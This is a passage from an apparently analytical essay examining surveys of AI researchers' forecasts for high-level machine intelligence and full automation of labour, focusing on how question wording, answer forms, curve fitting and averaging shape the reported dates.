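The remaining 16 years may reflect differences between the surveys rather than growing pessimism among experts. The 2016 definition of HLMI was much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. Grace says the later dates surprised her, given the progress in machine learning since the last survey, but less so because the definition had changed. The samples also differed. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants are committed to building it, and their median was 2040. The 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI authors gave a median of 2050, only six years before the 2016 figure. Müller and Bostrom also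 left "never" answers out of their medians, although only seven respondents answered "never" for a 50% chance.

Walsh (2017), *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, is closer in time to the 2016 survey. In January and February 2017, Walsh also asked 200 authors from AI conferences and 101 robotics experts when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 for the AI authors and 2065 for the roboticists. The median was 2039 for 548 readers of a news website, mostly non-experts.

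| | Milestone | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 survey, fixed-probabilities form | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2056 |
| Walsh, 2017, AI authors | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017, robotics experts | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2065 |
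| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical person | about 2068 |

Grace and colleagues call Walsh's question "almost identical" to theirs. Because their date of 2057 is close to his two dates, they suggest that their result holds for experts outside machine learning. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, which Grace and colleagues themselves expect to produce earlier dates, yet his experts gave later ones. Something else must have made his dates later, possibly the people he asked or the form of the answers. Walsh offered a fixed list of dates (2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, later, never) and interpolated to find the median. Both of his medians fall between 2050 and 2075, options 25 years apart, so a difference of four or eight years from the 2016 figure means very little.

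Walsh's results also show how much forecasts can differ when the question stays nearly the same. He used the same definition and probabilities as Müller and Bostrom, but the two surveys' median expert dates for an even chance are more than 20 years apart. Walsh had expected the gap because he suspected that researchers focused on general intelligence would predict an early arrival. Asking for dates in every survey removes one source of disagreement, but the choice of respondents can matter as much as the form of the question.

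Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked for years, in their case until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. Their median for a 50% chance was 50 years. This should be compared with the 2016 survey's median of 40 years rather than its 45-year aggregate, even though both surveys fitted the same kind of curve to their answers. The AI authors Walsh surveyed gave a median of 2061, the same year as the 45-year aggregate, but the match is a coincidence because only Walsh's figure is a median of respondents' dates.

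## How curve fitting and averaging affect the two gaps

HLMI and FAOL are 50 years apart in the raw medians and 77 years apart in the aggregate forecasts. The extra 27 years appear during the calculation, which moves FAOL 32 years later and HLMI only 5. (If the FAOL median is 100, the calculation adds 17 years instead of 27.)

This division is rough, because only the published dates include the fixed-years group, who tended to expect things later. Some of the 27 years must come from that group's answers rather than from the curves. But most of the gap between tasks and occupations exists before any curve fitting, as it does in the 2023 data, where the raw medians for a 50% chance were 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations.

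The gap between the two answer forms also exists in the answers respondents typed, but its size in years depends on the fitted curves because only one of the two groups gave dates.

### Dates beyond the last question

The fixed-years group gave a median chance of only 3% that FAOL would happen within 50 years, the longest period in the question, so the date when their forecast reaches 50% depends on the shape of the assumed curve.

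To illustrate, suppose an invented respondent gives FAOL a 3% chance within 50 years, and draw several gamma curves through that one point. With shape 1 the formula reduces to F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ). Setting F(50) = 0.03 gives a scale of

θ = 50 / (−ln 0.97) ≈ 1,642 years,

and the curve crosses 50% at θ × ln 2, or about 1,138 years. The same two steps for shapes 2 and 6 need a computer but work identically.

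| Shape *k* | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 20 years | Chance in 50 years | Crosses 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3% | 1,138 years |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 314 years |
| 6 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 3% | 123 years |

The three curves differ by at most about one percentage point over the period the question covered, but the dates they imply differ by a thousand years.

The organisers' method uses the answers for 10 and 20 years to choose among such curves. In 2016 the median answers were 0% and 0.01%. The squared errors against those medians add up to about 0.00018 for shape 1, 0.00003 for shape 2 and less than 0.0000001 for shape 6. A curve with shape 8 fits better still and crosses 50% at about 107 years, not far from the 90 years that the other group gave. But these differences in fit are tiny. Answering 5% instead of 3% for a single date changes a squared error by up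 to 0.0004, which is more than the total error for shape 1, the worst fit of these curves.

People also round small probabilities. Suppose the respondent had typed 1% for 20 years instead of 0.01%. Many people would regard these as the same belief ("almost certainly not"), but shape 2 would then fit best of the three curves, and the implied date would move from 123 years to 314.

The HLMI result depends much less on the choice of curve. The median chance within 40 years was 30%, only 20 percentage points below 50%. Gamma curves through 30% at 40 years reach 50% after 78 years with shape 1, 61 with shape 2 and 50 with shape 6. The size of the answer-form gap for HLMI is therefore uncertain, but the gap exists whichever curve is used, since even the earliest of these dates is later than the other group's 40 years for a 50% chance.

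Grace and colleagues made the published uncertainty band around their HLMI forecast by redrawing their respondents at random 10,000 times and recalculating the average. The band measures how much the forecast depends on who happened to answer. It doesn't measure how much the forecast depends on the assumption of gamma curves, because every redraw makes that same assumption.

### Replacing the gamma curve

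In December 2024 Adamczewski published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey that examined how closely the gamma curves match the answers. A gamma curve can rarely match all three points exactly, but the typical fit was acceptable. In roughly the worst 15% of fits, the curve passed through two of the answers and was barely affected by the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer.

One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fit reduced the chance of a later date from 10% to 0.02%.

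Adamczewski blames the way the organisers scored the fit. Squared error treats a miss of ten percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the scale, so turning 90% into 99.98% costs about as much as turning 45% into 55%. He recommends the log loss instead, which for a typed probability *p* and a curve's probability *q* is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

If *p* is 90% and *q* approaches 100%, the second term grows without limit, so a curve that nearly rules out the 10% chance the respondent left open is heavily penalised. Relative to a perfect match, the log loss is about 26 times as large when a 90% answer is fitted as 99.98% as when a 45% answer is fitted as 55%.

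He tried the log loss, other standard families of curves (the Weibull and the generalised gamma), and "flexible" curves of his own that pass exactly through all three answers. None of them changed the aggregate forecast much. He finds this somewhat surprising and says he doesn't fully understand it, though most of the gamma fits were decent to begin with. It probably also helps that the bad fits preserve the 50% answer, so even a curve that is wrong at the edges reaches 50% in about the right year.

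This result is reassuring about the choice of curve family, but it doesn't solve the extrapolation problem. All the families he tried have to extend past the last date in the question, where there are no answers to fit, so their agreement isn't evidence of what respondents believe about that later period.

The 2016 figure is also less robust than the 2023 figure he tested. In 2016, 97 people answered the FAOL question, and their median chance within 50 years was 3%. In 2023, 774 people answered, and the median was 10%. Gamma curves through 10% at 50 years reach 50% after 329 years with shape 1 and 90 years with shape 6, which is a wide range. Curves through 3% with the same shapes reach 50% after 1,138 and 123 years, an even wider range.

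### Averages and medians

How the organisers combine the respondents' curves into one matters more than which type of curve they fit. They average the probabilities for each year. The obvious alternative is to take the median instead.

Suppose three respondents give an event an even chance of happening within 20, 80 and 400 years, respectively, and all have gamma curves with shape 1. The respondent who said 80 is in the middle in every year, so the median curve is that person's curve.

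| | Average of the three curves | Median of the three curves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance | 17 years | 26 years |
| 50% chance | 72 years | 80 years |
| 80% chance | 345 years | 186 years |

The average reaches 20% early because the most optimistic person pulls it up, and reaches 80% very late because the most pessimistic person holds it down. The median doesn't depend on how extreme those two are. Adamczewski found that the median starts below the average and later overtakes it for every milestone he plotted from the 2023 survey, including HLMI and FAOL.

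With the organisers' method, his figures for the 2023 survey are these:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Difference | 20 years | 63 years | 733 years |

The article on the 2023 survey gives 2116 for the FAOL 50% year and a gap of 69 years. The gap between tasks and occupations depends greatly on the probability level chosen. The average reaches 80% only in 2843 because the most sceptical fifth or so of the combined probability keeps it below that level until then, so that year is hardly a forecast in the ordinary sense.

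Taking medians removes most of that tail. By 2500 most of the FAOL curves are close to 100%, so the median curve must pass 80% before then, at least three centuries earlier than the average does. The switch makes little difference at 50%. With medians and his flexible curves, Adamczewski gets 50% years for HLMI and FAOL very similar to the published ones, so a gap of six or seven decades remains. He chose the median for his own summary, which also merges the two questions into one estimate, but says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

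One reason he gives for choosing the median is that it produces the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. Averaging probabilities and averaging years can give very different results, because respondents can't name a date earlier than today but can name one a million years away. In the 2023 data, the median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000 years.

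Most of that number is probably an artefact of data cleaning. Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, and Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100,000,000. About 390 people answered this version of the FAOL question, so each replaced answer adds roughly 256,000 years to the mean, and three would account for nearly all of it. Grace and colleagues report that the exact value of the stand-in did not affect their results. That is plausible because their method averages people's probabilities for a given year, and someone whose date is 100 million or a billion years away adds about 0% to the average for 2100. If they had averaged years instead, the value they chose would have determined the result.

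An average of probabilities also changes little when a sceptic becomes more confident. Adamczewski compares forecasts of 1% and 10% with forecasts of 0.1% and 10%. The averages are 5.5% and 5.05%, although one forecaster's probability is ten times lower in the second pair. Some forecasting researchers prefer the geometric mean of the odds (for two forecasts, the square root of the odds multiplied together), which gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second.

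The geometric method doesn't work directly on the survey, because so many of the fitted curves are almost at 0% or 100% in any given year that the pooled forecast jumps to one extreme or the other. It worked only when he capped extreme forecasts, and the result depended largely on the cap he chose. When he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every probability above 90% to 90%, the method roughly reproduced the ordinary average. The published curves therefore amount to something like distrusting all forecasts more confident than nine to one, which he considers extreme, since the survey itself asked for dates at 10% and 90%. Strong doubts were more common about FAOL than about HLMI, so a method that gave them more weight would probably delay the FAOL forecast more than the HLMI forecast in the early decades.

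### Two camps on full automation

The 2023 FAOL forecasts for 2040 and 2060 are lopsided, but for 2080 and 2100 Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The HLMI forecasts also spread out in later years, but never split as sharply.

He reports the split without explaining it, but the typed answers suggest how it could arise. Among those who gave dates, the 15th percentile for a 50% chance of FAOL was 20 years and the 85th was 200. By 2090, the curve of someone who said 20 years is close to 100%, while the curve of someone who said 200 is still close to 0%. If the differences between respondents are larger than each respondent's own uncertainty, most of them will be near 0% or 100% in the years between their dates. For HLMI the same percentiles were 7 and 50 years, so the period in which respondents could split this way is much shorter.

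The two answer forms probably widen the split. Half of the fixed-years group gave FAOL a 10% chance or less within 50 years, and their curves are low at the start of the 2080s. But the people behind the range from 20 to 200 years all used the same answer form, so the form can't be the only cause of the split.

When opinion divides like this, the average for 2100 can be close to 50% even if few respondents give an answer near 50%. The average crosses 50% in roughly the year by which half the respondents have moved from the doubtful camp to the confident one, and a few people can shift that year. The 2016 aggregate for FAOL took 102 years to rise from 10% to 50%, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. If five of the 97 respondents had been in the other camp, the average would have changed by about five points and the date by about 13 years. The same change by five people in the larger HLMI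 group would have moved its date by less than two years.

Taking the median doesn't solve this. The median rises steeply as it passes from one cluster to the other, and the year it reaches 50% depends on the few respondents whose answers fall between the clusters.

### No way to answer "never"

Every gamma curve approaches 100% over time. Changing the scale can move the event arbitrarily far into the future, but the curve still can't represent a belief that there is, for example, a one in four chance that machines will never be able to do every job. The flexible curves can't either, because their probabilities over dates also add up to 100%.

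In the fixed-probabilities form, a respondent with that belief can give dates for 10% and 50% but not for 90%. Suppose she answers 50 years, 200 years and "never". The 2023 cleaning rule changes "never" to 100,000,000 years. The least-squares curve passes through her first two answers and misses the third, which adds only 0.01 to the squared error. The curve reaches 90% after about 530 years, although she said the probability would never get that high.

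In the fixed-years form, someone who thinks FAOL is impossible answers 0% three times. Any gamma curve that stays near 0% for 50 years fits those answers almost perfectly, whether it crosses 50% after 150 years or 150,000. The answers don't determine when the curve crosses 50%, so the fitted date depends on software details such as where the search starts and when it stops. In 2023, at least 15% of the people who answered the FAOL question in this form gave 0% for the furthest date.

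In another invented example, 60% of a group give FAOL a 50% chance of happening within 60 years, with shape 1 curves, and the other 40% are sure it will never happen. The average of these views levels off at 60% and crosses 50% after 155 years. If the fitting procedure instead gives the sceptics curves that reach 50% after 300 years, the average crosses 50% after 102 years, so leaving out "never" brings the date forward by about 50 years.

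It is unknown how many respondents would have chosen "never". Few typed it in 2023, when the form gave only a space for a number. The few "never" answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey are a poor guide, because that survey's definition was easier to meet than FAOL. The effect on HLMI is presumably small, because its 50% date falls within the range of years that respondents considered. If more than half the respondents had thought FAOL impossible, an average that reflected their view would never have reached 50%, but the fitted curves would still have produced a year.

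## What later surveys found when they repeated the comparisons

AI Impacts and its collaborators repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, in October 2023 and in December 2024. Each time they contacted people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and they changed little in the questionnaire. AI Impacts describes almost all of the 2022 questions as identical to those of 2016, and it describes the 2023 questions the same way in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The organisers added a few questions and, as Grace and colleagues note, made minor edits to some of the narrow tasks between 2016 and 2022. They kept the definitions of HLMI and FAOL and the other differences between the two questions.

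### The two dates since 2016

The dates below are the years at which the aggregate forecasts reach 50%, with the distance from the year of the survey in brackets.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 (45 years) | 2136 (120 years) | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (38 years) | 2164 (142 years) | 104 years | 3.7 |
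| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 (18 years) | 2098 (74 years) | 56 years | 4.1 |

The dates for the first three surveys come from the journal version of Grace and colleagues' report on the 2023 survey, published in October 2025. The 2024 dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio about the organisers' September 2026 paper.

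The respondents column counts everyone whose answers the organisers analysed, but each date is based on far fewer people's answers. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question, compared with 259 and 97 in 2016.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts widened by 29 years between the first two surveys, then narrowed in each of the next two. Most of the change came from the FAOL forecast, which moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier. The HLMI forecast moved earlier each time, by one, 13 and five years. The 2024 survey was the first in which the gap did not exceed 60 years.

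The last column suggests that respondents were not becoming more consistent, although the gap in years between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts narrowed in the last two rows. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for HLMI shortened by 37% and the wait for FAOL by 35%. Between 2023 and 2024, they shortened by 25% and 20%. When two waits shrink by about the same proportion, the longer one shrinks by more years, so the gap narrowed even though FAOL remained about four times as far away as HLMI. Relative to HLMI, FAOL was further off in 2024 than in any earlier survey.

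The 10% dates moved slightly later between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, from 2025 to 2027 for HLMI and from 2036 to 2037 for FAOL, while both 50% dates moved earlier. The two 10% dates were still about ten years apart.

### How much of the movement is real

The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, but the change may be mostly noise. The standard deviation of a set of probabilities can't exceed 50 percentage points, so the average of 97 people's probabilities has a standard error of at most about five points. On the slowly rising FAOL curve of 2016, five points amount to 13 years, so a 95% range could extend up to about 25 years either way. The 2022 date is also uncertain, because that survey's entire sample (738) was smaller than the group that answered the FAOL question in 2023.

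The same calculation for the 774 respondents in 2023 gives a margin of about seven years either way, or somewhat more because the curve flattens as it nears 50%. Chance is very unlikely to explain a 69-year gap. Adamczewski's recalculation puts the gap at 63 years, and the six-year difference comes from the method rather than from sampling.

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test on the drop from 2164 to 2116. The test compares the averages of two groups after discarding a share of the highest and lowest answers in each, which keeps the enormous numbers that stand in for "never" from determining the result. The result was p = .0052, meaning that if nothing had changed between the two surveys, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 190 tries. The equivalent test for HLMI gave p = .0001.

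Both tests cover only respondents who got the fixed-probabilities form, presumably because only they gave a date for a 50% chance. The tests show, for each question separately, that these respondents gave earlier dates in 2023 than their counterparts did in 2022. For FAOL, only about half the group got this form, and nobody has shown that the other half's forecasts changed significantly. The tests also don't address the gap between tasks and occupations.

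In 2023 the organisers also invited researchers from four publication venues beyond the two conferences used in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the change does not appear to have made the sample more optimistic. The uncertainty band around the 2023 forecast is much narrower than the 2022 one, but they warn that this reflects the larger sample rather than greater agreement among respondents.

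### What people typed in 2016 and 2023

The raw medians put the change in the gap in a different light.

| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 |
| FAOL, years until a 50% chance | 90 | 70 |
| Difference | 50 | 50 |
| FAOL, chance within 50 years | 3% | 10% |

The first two rows come from the fixed-probabilities form and the last from the fixed-years form. Both typical dates came 20 years closer, and the distance between them stayed at 50 years. (If the 2016 median for FAOL was 100, as the original article has it, the distance fell from 60 to 50.) People type round numbers, so the exact match is partly luck. But the aggregate gap also changed little over the same seven years, from 75 to 69. It rose to 104 in between, but that figure comes from the small 2022 survey.

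In proportional terms, the raw answers changed in the same way as the aggregates. Between 2016 and 2023, the median time until machines could do every task (HLMI) halved, while the median time until they could do every job (FAOL) fell by less than a quarter. The FAOL median therefore rose from 2.25 times the HLMI median to 3.5 times.

People asked for probabilities also became less sceptical about full automation, though their estimates had started very low. Half of them still gave it a 10% chance or less within 50 years. Among people asked about HLMI in the same form, the aggregate forecast reached 50% after 34 years. The size of the difference is rough because this compares a median with an average, but the gap between tasks and occupations clearly appears in this form too.

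### Other forecasts in the 2023 survey

The survey also provides a third estimate, which helps show whether the FAOL or HLMI forecast fits better with respondents' other beliefs. The organisers asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance during their time in it, then extended that rate into the future without allowing for any acceleration. In 2023 the median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than the 93 for FAOL. Because these projections cover individual areas, and the last area will take longer than the median one, the median should be earlier than a forecast for all areas, but 74 years is a long time for the remaining areas to take.

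The 50% dates for the narrow tasks moved earlier by only one year on average between 2022 and 2023, compared with 13 years for HLMI. Of the 32 repeated tasks, 21 moved earlier and 11 later. The average shift was smaller partly because respondents expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so those dates could not move 13 years earlier. But when Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with their 2016 dates, 15 had moved later. Of the four named jobs, truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon had also moved later since 2016, and only AI researcher had moved earlier. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to surpass people at everything sooner than respondents in 2016 had, but expected many of the individual tasks and jobs later.

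In the 2023 survey, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. This task, which was new to the later surveys, comes three years after HLMI. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because HLMI requires machines to do mathematics better than people do, and people haven't solved these problems either. The forecast for proving theorems good enough for a top journal, which people do all the time, was 22 years, just before HLMI. In 2023, as in 2016, the forecasts for tasks and for HLMI roughly fit together, but those for occupations did not fit with them.

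Just before the FAOL question, the 2023 survey asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named one in the "computer and mathematical" category (91 answers), which contains their own work, followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39).

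### Answer form in 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues also report that the fixed-years form produced systematically later forecasts in both 2022 and 2023, as it had in 2016. In their example, HLMI in 2023, the aggregate forecast reached 50% after 17 years (2040) among people who typed dates and after 34 years (2057) among people who typed probabilities. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight.

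The seventeen-year gap between the two question forms is larger than the change in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. If the organisers had used one form in 2022 and the other in 2023, the change could have looked far larger or disappeared.

In one respect the 2023 estimate is sounder than the 2016 one. In 2016 the fixed-years group's 50% date for HLMI was later than the last date in the question, so it had to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. In 2023 that group's forecast reached 50% at 34 years, between the question's second and third dates (20 and 40 years). The curves were needed only to interpolate between answers, which leaves much less room for the choice of curve to create a difference.

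It is harder to judge whether the effect of the answer form grew, because the data fit both an effect that stayed the same and one that grew. The fixed-probabilities form gave dates 29% nearer in the 2016 regression and 50% nearer in the 2023 figures. But the regression estimated the effect on an individual's date after adjusting for region, seniority and other traits, while the 2023 comparison used the average curves of two groups. The uncertainty range for the 29% estimate was 1% to 49%, which almost reaches the 2023 figure.

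For FAOL, the 2023 report does not give a separate 50% date for each form, but the typed answers conflict in the usual direction. The median respondent asked for dates put a 50% chance at 70 years, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave only a 10% chance at 50 years. A single gamma curve can pass through both points, but only with a shape parameter of about 16, which makes it far steeper than the curves that answers about distant events usually produce. It would give full automation a 10% chance over the first 50 years and a further 40% over the next 20. It seems more likely that the two groups, which differed only in the form they received, were giving different forecasts.

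Grace and colleagues also use the comparison to check that opinion had shifted. Respondents who gave probabilities forecast later than those who gave dates, but their 2023 figure of 34 years was still shorter than the 37 years for both groups combined in 2022. Because the 2022 figure included the earlier forecasts of people who gave dates, the figure for those who gave probabilities must have been above 37 that year. Forecasts therefore became earlier even among respondents who gave probabilities, so a change in the mix of question forms can't explain the shift.

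### The 2024 survey

For the fourth round, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%, compared with 21% in 2016. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies have published less and less at these venues.

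The FAOL date of 2098 is 56 years after the HLMI date, and Portfolio reports that the organisers still consider the reason for such a large gap unclear. Its article does not break down the results by answer form, so it does not show whether people who typed probabilities again gave later dates. It also does not include the number of people who answered the FAOL question or mention a change in wording. In October 2025, after collecting the 2024 answers but before publishing them, AI Impacts described all its surveys as very similar, which is indirect evidence that the wording changed little.

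The 2042 estimate is the most recent in the series. It comes from people who answered in December 2024, 21 months before the paper appeared, so it may not match what they would have said at publication.

### Why the repeats cannot find the cause

Three more surveys have made it implausible that the gap between tasks and occupations arose by chance in a sample of 97 people, as a sceptic could have argued before 2022. The samples were not fully separate, since someone who publishes every year could receive the survey more than once, but most 2023 respondents can't have been among the 352 of 2016. Three surveys and the pilots support the answer-form effect in the same way.

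Repeating the same questions made the surveys comparable, but it left the cause of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL timelines unclear. In every round, the questions about HLMI and FAOL differed in their definitions, in the assumption about science, and in the questions that came first. Any of these differences could produce the gap, so repeating them all together can't identify which one is responsible. To separate them, the organisers would have to change one at a time, for instance by giving a random half of the FAOL group the assumption about science.

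The organisers have also been open about which of the two dates they emphasise. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) led with 37 years until HLMI, counting to the original date of 2059, and noted that this figure "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation, which had been much later in 2016.

### The 2019 survey

One survey in the period did change the wording. Baobao Zhang, who had helped run the 2016 survey, led it in late 2019, and Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues published it in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. They asked about "human-level" machine intelligence, defined as the point when machines can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks (more than 90%) better than the median person paid to do them. The aggregate forecast was a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2060.

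The 2019 survey's date is almost the same as those from 2016 and 2022, though its event is easier to reach. The 2019 definition covers 90% of tasks instead of all of them, compares machines with the median human worker instead of human workers in general, and doesn't require machines to be cheaper. An easier event should come earlier, so either the 2019 respondents expected slower progress or people answer such questions without paying much attention to the exact definition. Because the sample and several parts of the definition changed at once, the date doesn't show which explanation is right. AI Impacts cites the changed definition as a reason not to compare much of the 2019 data with its own.

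The 2019 definition also doesn't help with the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Under the original definition, HLMI covers every task, so FAOL can't come after it. A machine could meet the 2019 definition without being able to perform surgery, for example, so a much later date for automating every job would be consistent with the 2060 forecast.

For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to people who had answered in 2016, and 49 replied. They are the only respondents in this literature whose HLMI forecasts can be compared over time. In 2016, this panel's aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2062, about the same as everyone else's. In 2019, it reached 50% in 2076. The wait until the 50% date grew from 46 years to 57, whereas it would have fallen to 43 if the panel had kept its earlier date.

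The 14-year change was not statistically significant, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the size of the panel. Differences in who responded can't explain it, because the same 49 people answered both times, so at least some of them must have given noticeably different forecasts. But the aggregate doesn't show how many did, or by how much, because moves in opposite directions cancel out. The average could stay the same even if all 49 changed their minds, or move 14 years later because a few changed their forecasts a great deal. A shift of that size in the same people over three years, in the opposite direction to the later surveys, suggests that differences of a decade between small groups of experts are unremarkable.

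## Explanations for the gap between tasks and occupations

Nobody has established why researchers expect machines to take so much longer to master all occupations than all tasks, and the organisers have become less sure of the reason. In 2017 they attributed the gap to the questions about jobs, and AI Impacts reported that asking people about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts". In the 2024 report, Grace and colleagues listed several possible explanations and wrote that they did not know which was right. Besides the missing assumption about science and the questions about jobs, they suggested that people might consider physical work only when asked about occupations, or might assume that FAOL requires adoption. The journal version of October 2025 does not mention physical work or adoption.

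The order of the questions in the occupations block helps to test these ideas. Respondents answered the FAOL question last, after the questions about single jobs. In the fixed-probabilities form, their median forecasts for a 50% chance were 50 years for the AI researcher and 100 years for the last job, compared with 40 years for HLMI in the other group. These forecasts were late before anyone read the words "full automation of labor", so the wording of the final question can't be the main cause of the gap.

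### The two questions side by side

The table compares the 2016 wordings, taken from AI Impacts' printout of the questionnaire. The last column shows whether each difference should move the FAOL date earlier or later relative to the HLMI date.

| | HLMI question | Occupations block | Effect on the FAOL date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the event | "high-level machine intelligence" | "full automation of labor" | Later, if it suggests people losing their jobs |
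| Scope | "every task" | "all occupations" | None or earlier, by the definitions |
| What machines must do | "can accomplish" | "could be built to carry out" | Earlier |
| Standard | Better and more cheaply than human workers | The same | None |
| Advantages of being human | Ignored | Ignored | None |
| "Think feasibility, not adoption" | Once | Once, plus a reminder | Earlier, if anything |
| Undisrupted science | Assumed | Not mentioned | Later |
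| Verb in the fixed-years form | "exists" | "will happen" | Later, if it suggests adoption |
| Labels on the probabilities | Numbers only | "Small", "even" and "high" chance, with numbers | Earlier, if anything |
| Questions just before | None | Five forecasts about single jobs | Unclear |

"Could be built" sets a lower bar than "can accomplish". If engineers knew by 2050 how to make a machine that tunes church organs but nobody had made one, organ tuning would be automatable under the FAOL definition, while HLMI, which has to exist, would still be missing a task. If respondents noticed this difference, FAOL should have come out earlier, so the other causes must outweigh it. AI Impacts kept "could be built" in its 2022 and 2023 questionnaires.

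The same sentence of the FAOL definition calls the work of an occupation "the task", so the organisers evidently thought of a job as one large task. Only the occupations group read that sentence, so the HLMI group had to decide for themselves whether "every task" covered whole jobs.

The questions also differ in whether they are limited to existing jobs. The survey described the four named jobs as "present-day occupations" and asked for an "existing" occupation that would be among the last to be automated, but the final question refers simply to "all occupations". Someone who believes that automation always creates new kinds of work might put FAOL very far away. Such people would have dated FAOL well after the last existing job, but the median for FAOL was no later than the median for that job.

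### The assumption about science

The survey did not tell the occupations group to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so anyone in that group who expected a war, a pandemic or a collapse of research funding could give later dates on that basis.

How likely would they have to think such a disruption was? Suppose that without one FAOL would be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date, as the definitions require. Let *d* be the chance that a disruption comes first in the futures where HLMI would otherwise have arrived by year *t*. Then

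P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ (1 − *d*) × P(HLMI by *t*),

and the survey's answers give a minimum value for *d*.

| | HLMI | FAOL | Smallest chance of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, median answers, within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 2016, median answers, within 40 years (HLMI) and 50 years (FAOL) | 30% | 3% | 90% |
| 2023, aggregate forecasts, by 2047 (HLMI) and 2051 (FAOL) | 50% | 20% | 60% |

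These values are rough, because medians and averages don't represent any one person's beliefs, but they are all implausibly high. They also conflict with other answers from the same block. The questions about single jobs lacked the assumption too, yet the median respondent in the fixed-years form gave retail salespeople a 60% chance of being automatable within 20 years and 91.5% within 50. Someone who was almost certain that science would break down within 20 years could not expect so much progress in the following 30.

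A defender of this explanation could reply that disruption is most likely in the futures where AI advances fastest, perhaps because systems well short of HLMI cause a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues report that respondents to the 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16% to AI advances ever causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A disruption would need a probability of about 30% by 2051 to bring the aggregate HLMI forecast down to the FAOL forecast. The survey didn't ask about wars or pandemics, so the comparison is incomplete.

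The narrow-task questions also lacked the assumption, yet respondents gave early dates for them. Omitting it may have added a few years to the FAOL forecast, but that can't explain a gap of several decades.

### Feasibility and adoption

In everyday speech, "full automation of labor" means a world in which nobody works. A respondent who read it this way would take the date when machines could do every job and add time for employers to buy them, legislators to permit them and customers to accept them. After testing their questions, Grace and colleagues thought this reading was possible, although it contradicts the instructions.

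The occupations group's forecasts for easy jobs were not late, which suggests that not everyone in the group was thinking about adoption. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities form gave truck drivers and retail salespeople each a 90% chance of being automatable within 20 years. As a forecast of adoption, that would mean replacing nearly every driver and shop assistant by 2036. Some respondents may have believed this, but the answers make more sense as forecasts of what machines could do.

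The forecasts don't fit the explanation that respondents started thinking about adoption only when they reached the phrase "full automation of labor" (FAOL). Just before that phrase, the survey asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, with the reminder "Remember to consider feasibility, not adoption." If the new phrase had shifted their thinking to adoption, the FAOL forecast should have been later than the date for that job, but it was not.

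The explanation also requires a very long delay. On the raw medians, employers would have to keep paying people for about 50 years to do work that machines could do better and for less. That could happen with judges or priests, but it would be strange in most of the economy. Some respondents probably did think about adoption, which would explain a late answer from any of them, but there is no sign that it explains the median.

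### What counts as a task

Some respondents might have taken "every task" to mean every mental task, especially in a question about machine "intelligence", and considered physical work only when asked about occupations such as surgeon and truck driver. If so, the gap would reflect pessimism about progress in robotics.

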